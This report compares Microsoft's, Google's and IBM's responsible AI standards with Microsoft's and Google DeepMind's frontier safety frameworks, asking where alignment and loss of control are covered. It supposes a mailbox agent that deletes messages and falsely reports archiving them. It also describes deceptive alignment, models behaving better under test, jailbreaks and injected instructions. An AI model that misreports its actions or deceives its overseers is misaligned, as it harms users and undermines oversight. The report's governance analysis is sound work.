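# How company responsible AI standards and frontier safety frameworks treat alignment

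## What are these two kinds of company document?

Large AI companies publish two kinds of rules for themselves. A responsible AI standard covers all of a company's AI products and groups its rules by the properties those products should have, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The term is Microsoft's, but this report also uses it for the principles that Google and IBM have published for the same purpose. A frontier safety framework covers only a company's most capable models. It describes how the company tests these models for abilities that could cause severe harm, and how it decides what safeguards they need.

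When a company builds a voice chatbot on one of its most advanced models, the responsible AI standard requires the product team to find out whether the chatbot serves some users worse than others. For example, academic researchers reported in March 2020 that speech-to-text products from across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft later conceded that its own testing before release had not taken enough account of how differently people speak.

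Under the frontier safety framework, specialists test how much the model beneath the chatbot would help someone build a weapon. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates this risk on four levels, from low to critical. If the model gives meaningful help to someone with, for example, an engineering education who wants to make and deliver a known biological weapon, Microsoft rates the risk as high, and the model needs further review and safeguards before release.

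A chatbot can meet a company's responsible AI standard but fail its frontier safety framework, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot that works equally well for all users may meet the standard but fail the framework because it would also help a terrorist. A chatbot that mishears half its users may fail the standard even if it is no use to a terrorist.

### Terms

Some failures fit neither check. Suppose the chatbot can also manage mailboxes, and a user asks it to archive her old messages. It deletes them and reports that it has archived them. It treated her no worse than other users, and it didn't help anyone get a weapon. The failure concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, as distinct from how capable it is. Misalignment means that a system pursues something they did not intend, whether or not harm follows. Loss of control is when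 people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. If the mailbox case is more than a plain error, it is misalignment without loss of control, since the user can still switch the chatbot off.

Microsoft's 2026 framework defines loss of control a little differently, as a model's ability to bring such a situation about through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms". This definition describes an ability rather than a situation, and much of the subject depends on a related distinction between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Testers measure a capability by pushing the model as hard as they can and recording its best result. For a propensity, they have to watch what the model does without pushing, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

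*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research non-profit METR, covers the worst case of misalignment, called deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' aims while they are watching but secretly pursues conflicting ones. The survey also quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must define their risk tiers by capability and may add propensity.

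In responsible AI documents, a principle is a short statement of what AI should be like, and the quality it names, such as fairness, is a property. A standard turns principles into work for product teams. One of Microsoft's principles is "People should be accountable for AI systems." Its standard breaks accountability into goals, such as impact assessments, data governance and human oversight, and each goal into requirements, which are the steps a team must take.

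A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence. A model can stop meeting this definition when better ones appear, so companies need a more practical test for deciding which models to examine. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered models that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, and any model whose main training run took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A year later, Microsoft removed the threshold and tied the scope to the laws of the European Union, California and New York.

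### Two origins

Responsible AI standards are the older kind. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, says the firm began work on AI principles in 2016, and by the end of 2018 Microsoft, Google and IBM had each published a set. Most commercial AI systems at that time were trained on past data to do one job, such as transcribing speech, ranking job applicants or recognising a face. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), people assessed the risks of such systems mainly by looking at a single model, its training data and a defined use. People repeatedly complained that these systems made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and that nobody outside the firm, and often nobody inside, could tell how they reached a result. The principles of fairness and transparency address these complaints fairly directly. Microsoft also drew on human rights law, and in 2018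 it commissioned an assessment of AI's effects on human rights.

Principles of this sort are too general for an engineer to build by. Microsoft introduced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019 and published the second in 2022, after a year of work by researchers, engineers and policy staff. The decisions it announced with the second version suggest that the standard was concerned with what a particular product might do, or let customers do, to particular people. Microsoft withdrew face recognition features meant to infer a person's emotional state, partly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is, and restricted access to a tool that makes synthetic copies of real voices.

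Frontier safety frameworks date from 2023. METR, which introduced the idea and so is not a neutral source, dates the first pilot to September of that year, at Anthropic. OpenAI adopted its own framework by the end of the year. Microsoft did not yet have one, but in a statement before that autumn's AI summit in the United Kingdom, Microsoft (2023) described a board it shared with OpenAI for reviewing frontier models before release. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), issued version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, counts it as the third company with such a policy.

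Four days later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to do what three were already doing. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft among the signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the addition of further organisations in February 2025.

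In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, which the British government expected in early 2025. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for this work, and to be open about how they carried it out, except where the information was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

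The commitments are voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the government's announcement and said regulation would have to accompany them.

The governments did not prescribe which severe risks a company must cover. The terms "alignment" and "loss of control" do not appear in the commitments, which come closest in a passing mention of "modifying system behaviours" as one way to reduce risk. Each company was to define its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others where appropriate, so a framework would cover alignment only if the company chose to include it. Only one of the company statements in the UK government's announcement, from the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, mentioned aligning AI systems with human values.

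Google and Microsoft met the deadline. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025, and Microsoft published its first the same month, explicitly tracing it to Seoul. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, and IBM was not one of them.

### The documents up to late 2026

The table lists the three firms' main documents. The date in the last row comes from Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which describes how the company rebuilt its standard over the preceding year.

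| Date | Company | Document | Kind and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Microsoft, Google, IBM | Each firm's AI principles | Responsible AI |
| Autumn 2019 | Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard, version 1 | Responsible AI; internal only |
| 2022 | Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard, version 2 | Responsible AI; public |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Frontier; autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning research |
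| 21 May 2024 | Google, IBM, Microsoft | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Joint promise to publish a frontier framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Frontier; misuse and deceptive alignment |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, version 1 | Frontier; weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Frontier; misuse, machine learning research, misalignment |
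| February 2026 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, revised | Frontier; adds loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Frontier; adds a lower tier of tracked levels |
| 1 September 2026 | Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard, rebuilt | Responsible AI; adds rules for frontier models and agents |

Microsoft does not appear to have replaced its frontier framework since, as its September report still links to the February text. It is less certain whether Google has replaced its own. In July 2026, the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* was 3.1. On 23 September, the trade-press article *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported tracked tiers and a higher security level. Both are features of version 3.1, so it was probably still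 in force then. But Google issued no press release for 3.1. It added a note to the blog post in which Google DeepMind (2025) had presented version 3.0, and it could release a successor the same way.

### The question about alignment

The documents give some reason to doubt the usual claim that alignment appears in frontier safety frameworks and is missing from responsible AI standards. When METR listed the threats that each of the twelve policies covered at the end of 2025, only three of the companies named misalignment or loss of control: Google DeepMind, the South Korean firm Naver, and xAI. Microsoft was not one of them. Cohere and NVIDIA had included a typical responsible AI concern in their frontier policies. Cohere's covered outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covered unlawful discrimination on a large scale.

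Responsible AI standards can also cover subjects that frontier frameworks address. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard now has requirements that apply only in named cases, such as frontier models and agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Microsoft intends the standard to lead teams to the same expectations as its frontier framework. A product team could well find a rule about alignment in the standard under another name.

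The usual claim therefore needs checking against the texts of Microsoft, Google and IBM. So far as it holds, it also needs explaining, and the difference in age between the two kinds of document is only one possible explanation. The answer matters most for accountability. Both firms with a frontier framework present it as part of a larger system. Microsoft calls its framework "integrated" with its wider AI governance, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is meant to complement Google's other safety practices. That is reassuring if every kind of failure is assigned to someone under one part of the system or another. When the chatbot deletes the mailbox and reports that it has not, someone at the company should have been responsible for checking for that failure beforehand, and it is not obvious whether that job belongs to the product team or to the people who test frontier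 models.

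## What does a responsible AI standard require of a product team?

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns the company's principles into a list of tasks for product teams, and most of those tasks produce a document that someone outside the team can check. This section follows the second version, from June 2022, because it appears to be the latest with a public full text. Microsoft (2022) removed internal links, references and examples before releasing it, but the public text still shows what a team has to do, in what order, and what happens when a product falls short.

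### From principle to evidence

Microsoft states each of its six principles in a single sentence. Its *Principles and approach* gives the fairness principle as "AI systems should treat all people fairly" and follows this with a question about how a system might do so. The Standard divides the principles into 17 goals, each describing an outcome, and sets out 87 numbered requirements for reaching them.

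| Principle | Goal | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 Impact assessment | All AI systems |
| | A2 Oversight of significant adverse impacts | All AI systems |
| | A3 Fit for purpose | All AI systems |
| | A4 Data governance and management | All AI systems |
| | A5 Human oversight and control | All AI systems |
| Transparency | T1 System intelligibility for decision making | Systems meant to inform decisions by or about people |
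| | T2 Communication to stakeholders | All AI systems |
| | T3 Disclosure of AI interaction | Systems that could pass for a person, or that make or alter realistic images, audio or video |
| Fairness | F1 Quality of service | Systems that might serve some groups worse, if Microsoft could fix this by building them differently |
| | F2 Allocation of resources and opportunities | Systems that directly affect access to such things as jobs, loans, housing or healthcare |
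| | F3 Minimization of stereotyping, demeaning, and erasing outputs | Systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 Reliability and safety guidance | All AI systems |
| | RS2 Failures and remediations | All AI systems |
| | RS3 Ongoing monitoring, feedback, and evaluation | All AI systems |
| Privacy and security | PS1 Privacy Standard compliance | Wherever Microsoft's Privacy Standard applies |
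| | PS2 Security Policy compliance | Wherever Microsoft's Security Policy applies |
| Inclusiveness | I1 Accessibility Standards compliance | Wherever Microsoft's Accessibility Standards apply |

The privacy, security and inclusiveness goals have no requirements of their own. Each is one sentence that refers the team to another company policy. The three fairness goals are detailed but apply only to certain systems, so none of them would probably apply to a system that predicts when a lift needs repair.

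The team completes an Impact Assessment early on, typically while still defining the product. This form, whose template Microsoft has published, covers the system's intended uses, the people it affects and the harm it might do them. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development begins. The team then revises it at least once a year, when adding an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

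After that, most of the detailed goals follow a similar pattern. The team decides what to measure and writes down its Responsible Release Criteria, the results the system should reach before release. It runs the tests, records the results and tells customers what they need to know. Labels on the requirements show which evidence goes into the Impact Assessment and which tests the team must keep repeating after release. For platform services sold to outside customers, they also show which evidence goes into a Transparency Note, which explains what the service can and cannot do.

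The evidence can be specific. Under goal RS2, for example, a team must document how long it would take to roll back the entire system after an unforeseen failure, and how long to switch off a single feature. The Standard also recommends tools, such as the Fairlearn software package for assessing fairness, but does not require them.

### Fairness, from start to finish

The relevant goal for a voice chatbot's speech recognition is F1, under which Microsoft designs systems to "provide a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups".

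The chatbot's team must first consider where people will use the chatbot and for what, and list the groups at risk of worse service. The list must include groups defined by one factor, such as age, and groups defined by several together, such as older speakers of a regional dialect. The team then checks whether its data sets include these groups and collects more data on any that are missing.

Next, the team chooses its measurements and test data, and sets any "target minimum performance level for all groups" and the largest acceptable difference between groups. The Standard contains no figures for either target, so the team picks its own. Suppose it decides that the chatbot should get no more than 10 words in 100 wrong for any group, and that the gap between groups should be no more than 3. If tests then find 8 errors per 100 words for one group and 15 for another, the chatbot has missed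 both targets.

The team must now reconsider the design, including the training data and the training algorithm, to raise the weaker result and narrow the gap. The Standard acknowledges that this may appear to affect the system's performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". The team must consult its attorney about these tradeoffs. If a gap remains, the team documents any "justifiable factors" that account for it. Microsoft gives the example of background noise in speech recognition. Finally, the team publishes information for customers about the groups that may get worse service, the remaining differences and the factors behind them.

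A team can therefore complete every step of F1 and still release a chatbot that mishears one group nearly twice as often as another, as long as it has measured the difference and told its customers. This requirement is weaker than the principle that AI should treat all people fairly, but a reviewer can check whether the team has met it.

Microsoft says the Standard records the procedure it followed to improve its speech-to-text products after the 2020 academic study. The company brought in a sociolinguist, a specialist in how speech varies between social groups, and tried to collect more varied recordings. Its announcement of the Standard does not give the error rates after this work, so the episode explains the procedure's origin but is weaker evidence that it works.

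### Human oversight, from start to finish

Goal A5 requires every AI system to "include capabilities that support informed human oversight and control". The team first identifies the people who will troubleshoot, manage, operate, oversee and control the system during and after deployment. It then works out what these people need from the system, such as features, alerts, reports or training material.

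Microsoft requires the people who oversee a system to understand what it is for, how to work with it, how to interpret its behaviour, and "when and how to override, intervene, or interrupt the system". They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The team has to test whether its design achieves this. It must define a test of whether people can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use", set release criteria, and run the test on a nearly finished version. For a chatbot that manages mailboxes, a researcher might have it start deleting the wrong messages while an administrator is using it, and see whether she notices and stops it in time. If she could not find the stop button, that would count against the product. If another company controls the interface, Microsoft has to give that company guidance instead.

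If the product misses its criteria, the team consults the reviewers named in the Impact Assessment and writes a plan for how "the gap will be managed until it can be closed". For the most sensitive products, it also consults the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that administers the Standard. A5 does not require the team to delay the release.

Under Goal A3, if evidence shows that a product is not fit for an intended use, the team must stop presenting it as suitable for that use and warn current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. Microsoft connects this goal with its withdrawal of emotion recognition and says the goal now helps it judge in advance whether a system is valid.

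Goal A5 tests whether a person can control the system. A team could pass with a chatbot that often departs from its instructions, as long as people reliably catch it. Under other goals, some of these departures would count as errors, measured against a stated use and an acceptable error rate. But those goals would not distinguish a system that fails at its task from one that pursues a different task.

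### The rebuilt Standard of 2026

For several years after 2022, Microsoft added separate rules to supplement the Standard without rewriting it. It issued requirements for generative AI in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on systems that remember their users, agents that operate a computer, and agents that act with increasing independence. According to a Microsoft summary page, the rebuilt version incorporates policies that were previously separate. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop it, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws in the process.

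The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter is new, and covers applications that other companies built and Microsoft provides to its employees or outside users.

Under the Deployer Chapter, a team begins with the original developer's documentation. Microsoft does not allow deployment if the use falls into one of its restricted categories. Otherwise, the team evaluates the risks of its own intended use and of foreseeable misuse, adds safeguards, and documents the risk that remains. It also has to record its reasons for going ahead. The people who supervise the application need training and a way to override or halt it.

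The Developer Chapter has separate rules for models, platform services and applications. Microsoft's image generator shows why this makes sense. MAI-Image-2 is a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Outside developers can reach it through Foundry, a platform service, and the public can use it in Bing Image Creator, an application. Each layer gives Microsoft different opportunities to prevent harm:

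- Model: the developers filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse material out of the training data, tested the model, and manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images.
- Platform service: before offering the model on Foundry, the team added classifiers to filter users' requests and the resulting images, with stricter filtering for pictures of children.
- Application: teams added instructions that steer the model towards caution in risky cases, and automated judges that review each finished picture.

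For example, an earlier model, MAI-Image-1, could generate pictures of children from prompts that didn't ask for them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures.

Agents have no layer of their own, since a model, a platform service or an application can each have agentic capabilities. Microsoft's Developer Chapter also separates core requirements from scenario requirements, and it covers agents under the scenario requirements. Core requirements apply to everything in a layer. The first is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for additional rules. Those rules are the scenario requirements, which also cover sensitive interactions and frontier models.

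Microsoft describes its rules on sensitive interactions in the most detail. They cover open-ended conversations with a system that remembers the user between sessions. Teams must use techniques to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) says the core requirements always apply, while the scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks change. It also says that some of the company's most rigorous measures apply to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, but it does not list those measures.

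Microsoft does not appear to have published the full text of the new Standard. Its transparency report, the accompanying post and the summary page describe how the Standard is organised but do not reproduce its requirements. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new Standard keeps F1 and A5 as worded in 2022, or exactly what a team must prove about an agent before releasing it. Any claim about what the current Standard leaves out is therefore less certain than the same claim about the 2022 text.

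### Sensitive Use review

Microsoft does not leave every decision to the product team and its usual reviewers. Under goal A2 of the 2022 Standard, a team must report certain systems to the Office of Responsible AI, which gives them a Sensitive Use review and may add requirements. The review has continued under the rebuilt Standard. Microsoft now lists three triggers, and any one of them is enough if it could result from a foreseeable use or misuse of the system:

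- A consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
- Significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alert system in a factory.
- A restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that could deter people from assembling.

Microsoft's voice-copying tool, Custom Neural Voice, went through an early review of this kind. The danger was that customers would use it to impersonate people, so Microsoft restricted access, defined acceptable uses in advance, and added technical controls to help ensure that the speaker took an active part in creating the copy.

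A more recent case is Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records. The Microsoft team behind it worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without enough information. A user who asks about calf pain, for example, may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, helped evaluate it before release.

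Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Over the same period, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a more routine review before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and a tool directs them to the requirements that fit the level of risk. Microsoft does not report how many products either process stopped or delayed, so these figures don't measure how strict the reviews are.

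All three triggers describe effects on people, whatever the cause, and none concerns what a model is trying to do. A hiring system qualifies because it can keep someone from getting a job, whether through biased data, a programming error or an aim its developers never intended. A system that pursued the wrong aim without foreseeably affecting anyone's opportunities, safety or rights would not qualify under the triggers as written.

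Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails, schedule meetings and carry out other tasks in a user's work account, qualified for Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities. Such capabilities are not among the three triggers for review, and Microsoft does not explain why they qualified. The reviewers may have reasoned that an agent with access to someone's work account could foreseeably cause one of the listed harms. Or they may have a further ground for taking cases, since the programme now covers emerging technologies as well as sensitive uses. In either case, Cowork was reviewed because of its ability to act, not because of any evidence about what it tended to do.

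The reviewers mainly examined familiar concerns, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safeguards), instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, harmful content, accuracy and robustness. The product team also tested Cowork's ability to stick to its task, which comes closer to the question of aims. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas", but gives no figure or baseline.

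Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. The exception is sensible, but an agent that treated a request to archive old messages as permission to alter the mailbox might delete them without asking again.

### Google's AI Principles

Google's best-known responsible AI document is much shorter. The company published its AI Principles in June 2018, with seven objectives for its AI:

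1. Be socially beneficial.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias.
3. Be built and tested for safety.
4. Be accountable to people.
5. Incorporate privacy design principles.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with these principles.

In a separate list, Google named four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights.

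On 4 February 2025, the day Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its frontier framework, Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad principles: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. The new text still mentions international law and human rights, as standards that oversight should respect, but it no longer rules out weapons or surveillance by name.

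That list was the part of the 2018 document that worked most like a rule. An employee or a journalist could ask whether a project was a weapon and, in a clear case, get an answer. Showing that a project is not bold or collaborative enough is much harder. Microsoft still has something similar in its restricted uses, although the 2022 text refers to their definitions without including them.

Human oversight shows the difference between a principle and a requirement most clearly. In its 2018 principles, Google promised that its AI technologies would "be subject to appropriate human direction and control", and in the 2025 version it promises "appropriate human oversight". Microsoft has an equally general principle, that people should be accountable for AI systems. But under A5, a Microsoft team must also name the people who will oversee the system, test whether they can do it, and document a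 plan if they cannot. A team that had done none of this could still claim to believe in appropriate human oversight, but it would have no test results to show. IBM's pillars, such as fairness and explainability, are principles like Google's.

Google's product teams may still work under detailed rules. The progress report Google issued with the 2025 revision describes requirements for models and applications, and a review by senior staff before launch. But Google does not appear to have published those requirements in nearly as much detail as Microsoft's 2022 text, so outsiders have to rely on the company's description of them. Since Microsoft rebuilt its Standard, outsiders have largely had to rely on that company's description too.

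## How does a frontier safety framework decide whether a model may be released?

Microsoft and Google DeepMind decide whether to release a model in roughly the same way. They compare its test results with written thresholds. If it has reached one, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They differ on which models they test and what the safeguards must achieve.

### Microsoft's procedure

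Microsoft tracks five capabilities in the February 2026 version of its framework. It has written thresholds for three of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which is the ability to complete expert-level tasks without a human. Microsoft is still researching how to test models for the other two, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and how much risk to accept, so the scoring described below applies only to the first three.

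Microsoft first screens models that count as frontier models under European, Californian and New York law. It also screens models it has substantially fine-tuned, including other companies' models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and Microsoft considers it substantial when it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If another company has not disclosed how much computing it used, Microsoft assumes 10^25 arithmetic operations, which puts the cut-off at about 3.3 × 10^24.

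The screening does not involve weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, for six general abilities that it regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every good model passes can't show which is ahead. It screens a model several times during training and again before release. It then repeats the screening at least every six months, because better tools and further fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

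Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful early sign currently available, and intends to screen for dangerous capabilities more directly as the tests improve. Until then, the screening could miss a model with ordinary general scores but unusual skill in one dangerous area, perhaps a small model trained mainly on virology papers. The framework also sets no score at which a model counts as "demonstrating frontier capabilities", so outsiders cannot tell how strict the screening is.

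A model that does show frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, in which specialists test for the dangerous capabilities themselves. They try to find the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. The ordinary version of a chatbot might refuse to answer their questions, and they would learn little about what it can do. So they may fine-tune it on the dangerous task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools, or set several copies to work together. Their effort should reflect the resources of the attackers Microsoft has in mind.

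The specialists write down their assumptions and any doubts about their methods. When they score the model, they consider both its raw ability and how much it adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### The four scores

Microsoft gives the model a separate score of low, medium, high or critical for each capability. The scale for advanced autonomy runs as follows.

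| Score | What the model can do | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Complete a few basic tasks, such as software engineering work that a person would finish in under an hour | Release allowed under the Responsible AI Program |
| Medium | Complete more complex tasks alone, such as software engineering that would take a person a few hours, but only with human help when complex errors arise or the operating environment changes | Release allowed under the Responsible AI Program |
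| High | Complete a range of general tasks alone that would take a person several days, correcting complex errors appropriately; or complete the vast majority of coding tasks alone, as well as a human expert | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research and development for a fraction of what human labour costs, and greatly speed it up | Further review and safeguards |

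Microsoft would rate a model medium if it can finish a three-hour programming job alone but gets stuck when an update changes the software it is working with. A model that reliably finishes a full day's work and corrects its own mistakes is harder to rate, because it exceeds the description of medium but does not clearly meet that of high. Microsoft says it chose descriptions over numbers because the science is young and assessors need flexibility. As a result, two careful assessors could give the same model different ratings, one of which would require further review.

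Microsoft's frontier framework connects to the company's responsible AI rules through its wording for low and medium scores: "Deployment allowed in line with Responsible AI Program requirements." A model that scores low or medium on everything needs no further review under the frontier framework, but it must still meet the company's ordinary AI rules before release. Those rules also apply to models that score higher and to all the models that Microsoft never screens.

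The chatbot that deleted a user's messages would probably take this route. Archiving a mailbox takes a person well under an hour, so the ability to do it would not raise the underlying model's rating above low. Unless the model scored higher in another area, any further checks would have to come from the responsible AI program.

### Safeguards and reassessment

If the model scores high or critical on any capability, Microsoft first secures its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. For a high score, Microsoft encrypts the weights, restricts access to them, and has specialists simulate an attempt to steal them. These measures should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. Microsoft concedes that security practices for a critical score still need work.

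The company then adds safeguards against misuse. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, or release it to a small group of trusted users first. Even for a model that needed the full frontier assessment, Microsoft also writes guidance for the teams that will build products on it. The guidance covers the remaining risks of bias and discrimination, which those teams will probably have to test for themselves.

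After adding the safeguards, Microsoft assesses the model again, and the score must now be low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it has committed to pausing development and deployment until better safeguards exist. Otherwise, senior executives receive a recommendation to release the model, which must include arguments that the model's risk is now low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation make release secure and trustworthy.

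The second score makes good sense for weapons. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents would be low risk, since that level covers models that do not respond to such questions. The score makes less sense for autonomy. Customers would pay for a model because it can do several days' work alone, and training it to refuse malicious requests would leave that ability intact. On a literal reading, Microsoft could not release such a model without making it less useful. Microsoft may have more latitude to release it, since assessors can consider safeguards in the wider system and conditions outside the model. But the framework does not explain how those would lower a high autonomy score to medium.

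### Google DeepMind's procedure

Google DeepMind's framework covers models whose general abilities, especially at reasoning and acting as agents, approach or exceed those of Google's other models. The company does not tie this scope to particular laws.

The main threshold is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), the level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets a CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

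Uplift is the advantage an attacker gains over someone without generative AI. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do, multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack that would cost £1 billion from 1% to 3%. The additional expected harm is 2% of £1 billion, or £20 million. Google DeepMind does not publish the amount it considers severe, so this threshold, like Microsoft's, leaves much to judgement.

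Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, though it may make an exception for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. The most direct evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test for the dangerous abilities that define each critical capability level (CCL). Each CCL also has a slightly lower alert threshold. When a model crosses it, Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

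Experts then look more closely at how near the model is to the CCL, and Google DeepMind draws up a response plan. Most plans involve adding safeguards. But if the experts conclude that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the company may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if a test has turned out to be much easier than the real activity it represents. Because the company has this option, crossing an alert threshold does not commit it to any particular safeguard.

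Version 3.1 added the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm. For CBRN, both the TCL and the CCL concern help for people or groups with low to medium resources. A model reaches the TCL when its help creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm, and the CCL when the additional expected harm is severe. There is no cyber TCL yet, so a model whose help with cyberattacks falls short of severe harm reaches no cyber threshold.

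A model that reaches either level needs safeguards and an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. At a CCL, Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, which is a written, assessable argument that severe risks are now acceptably low. For the cyber CCL, the safety case might draw on tests of how often the model refuses to help an attacker and how easily testers can get around those refusals, as well as on how many people will have access.

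Google DeepMind might also consider what competitors offer. If another company already provides an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This argument is sound for a single release, but if several companies rely on it, each can cite the others' models to justify weaker safeguards, and the total risk can rise even though no single release seemed to add much.

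An internal governance body makes the final decision. For misuse risks, Google requires this review only before external release, because it believes background checks and restricted access already address misuse by its own employees. The framework treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk, though Google's other responsibility practices still apply to it.

Google DeepMind can release a model that remains at the cyber CCL if the safety case persuades the reviewers, whereas Microsoft needs to bring the model's score back down. This avoids the difficulty with autonomy, because Google DeepMind can accept that a model is highly capable and base its argument on the safeguards around it. The decision then depends more on the quality of that argument, and Google DeepMind says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

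### How a threshold differs from a required property

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard applies to every AI system, however harmless. A frontier framework excludes most models from further testing early on, so specialists don't have to test a model that predicts lift repairs for knowledge of nerve agents. This makes the decision to exclude a model as important as any later test.

Frontier assessments also require a different kind of evidence. A team can show that a chatbot serves two groups of speakers equally well by measuring and comparing the error rates for each group. But to show that a model is below a threshold, testers have to establish that it cannot do something, and a failed attempt doesn't prove this because another team with more time or better tools might succeed. The reliability of a "threshold not reached" result therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit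 the capability.

A general improvement in a model can therefore help a company meet its responsible AI standard but cause problems under its frontier safety framework. For example, a new training method that makes a chatbot better at understanding all its users and at planning long tasks brings the product team closer to meeting the fairness and reliability requirements, but it may also push the model over a frontier threshold.

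Microsoft's frontier framework covers far fewer models and kinds of harm than its responsible AI standard, but it is stricter about release. A team can still release a chatbot that misses its fairness targets, but it must not release a model with a high weapons score that Microsoft cannot reduce.

### Results for Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is the fullest public account of an assessment under either framework. It applies version 3.0 of the framework, which predates the TCLs. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL and was acceptable for release.

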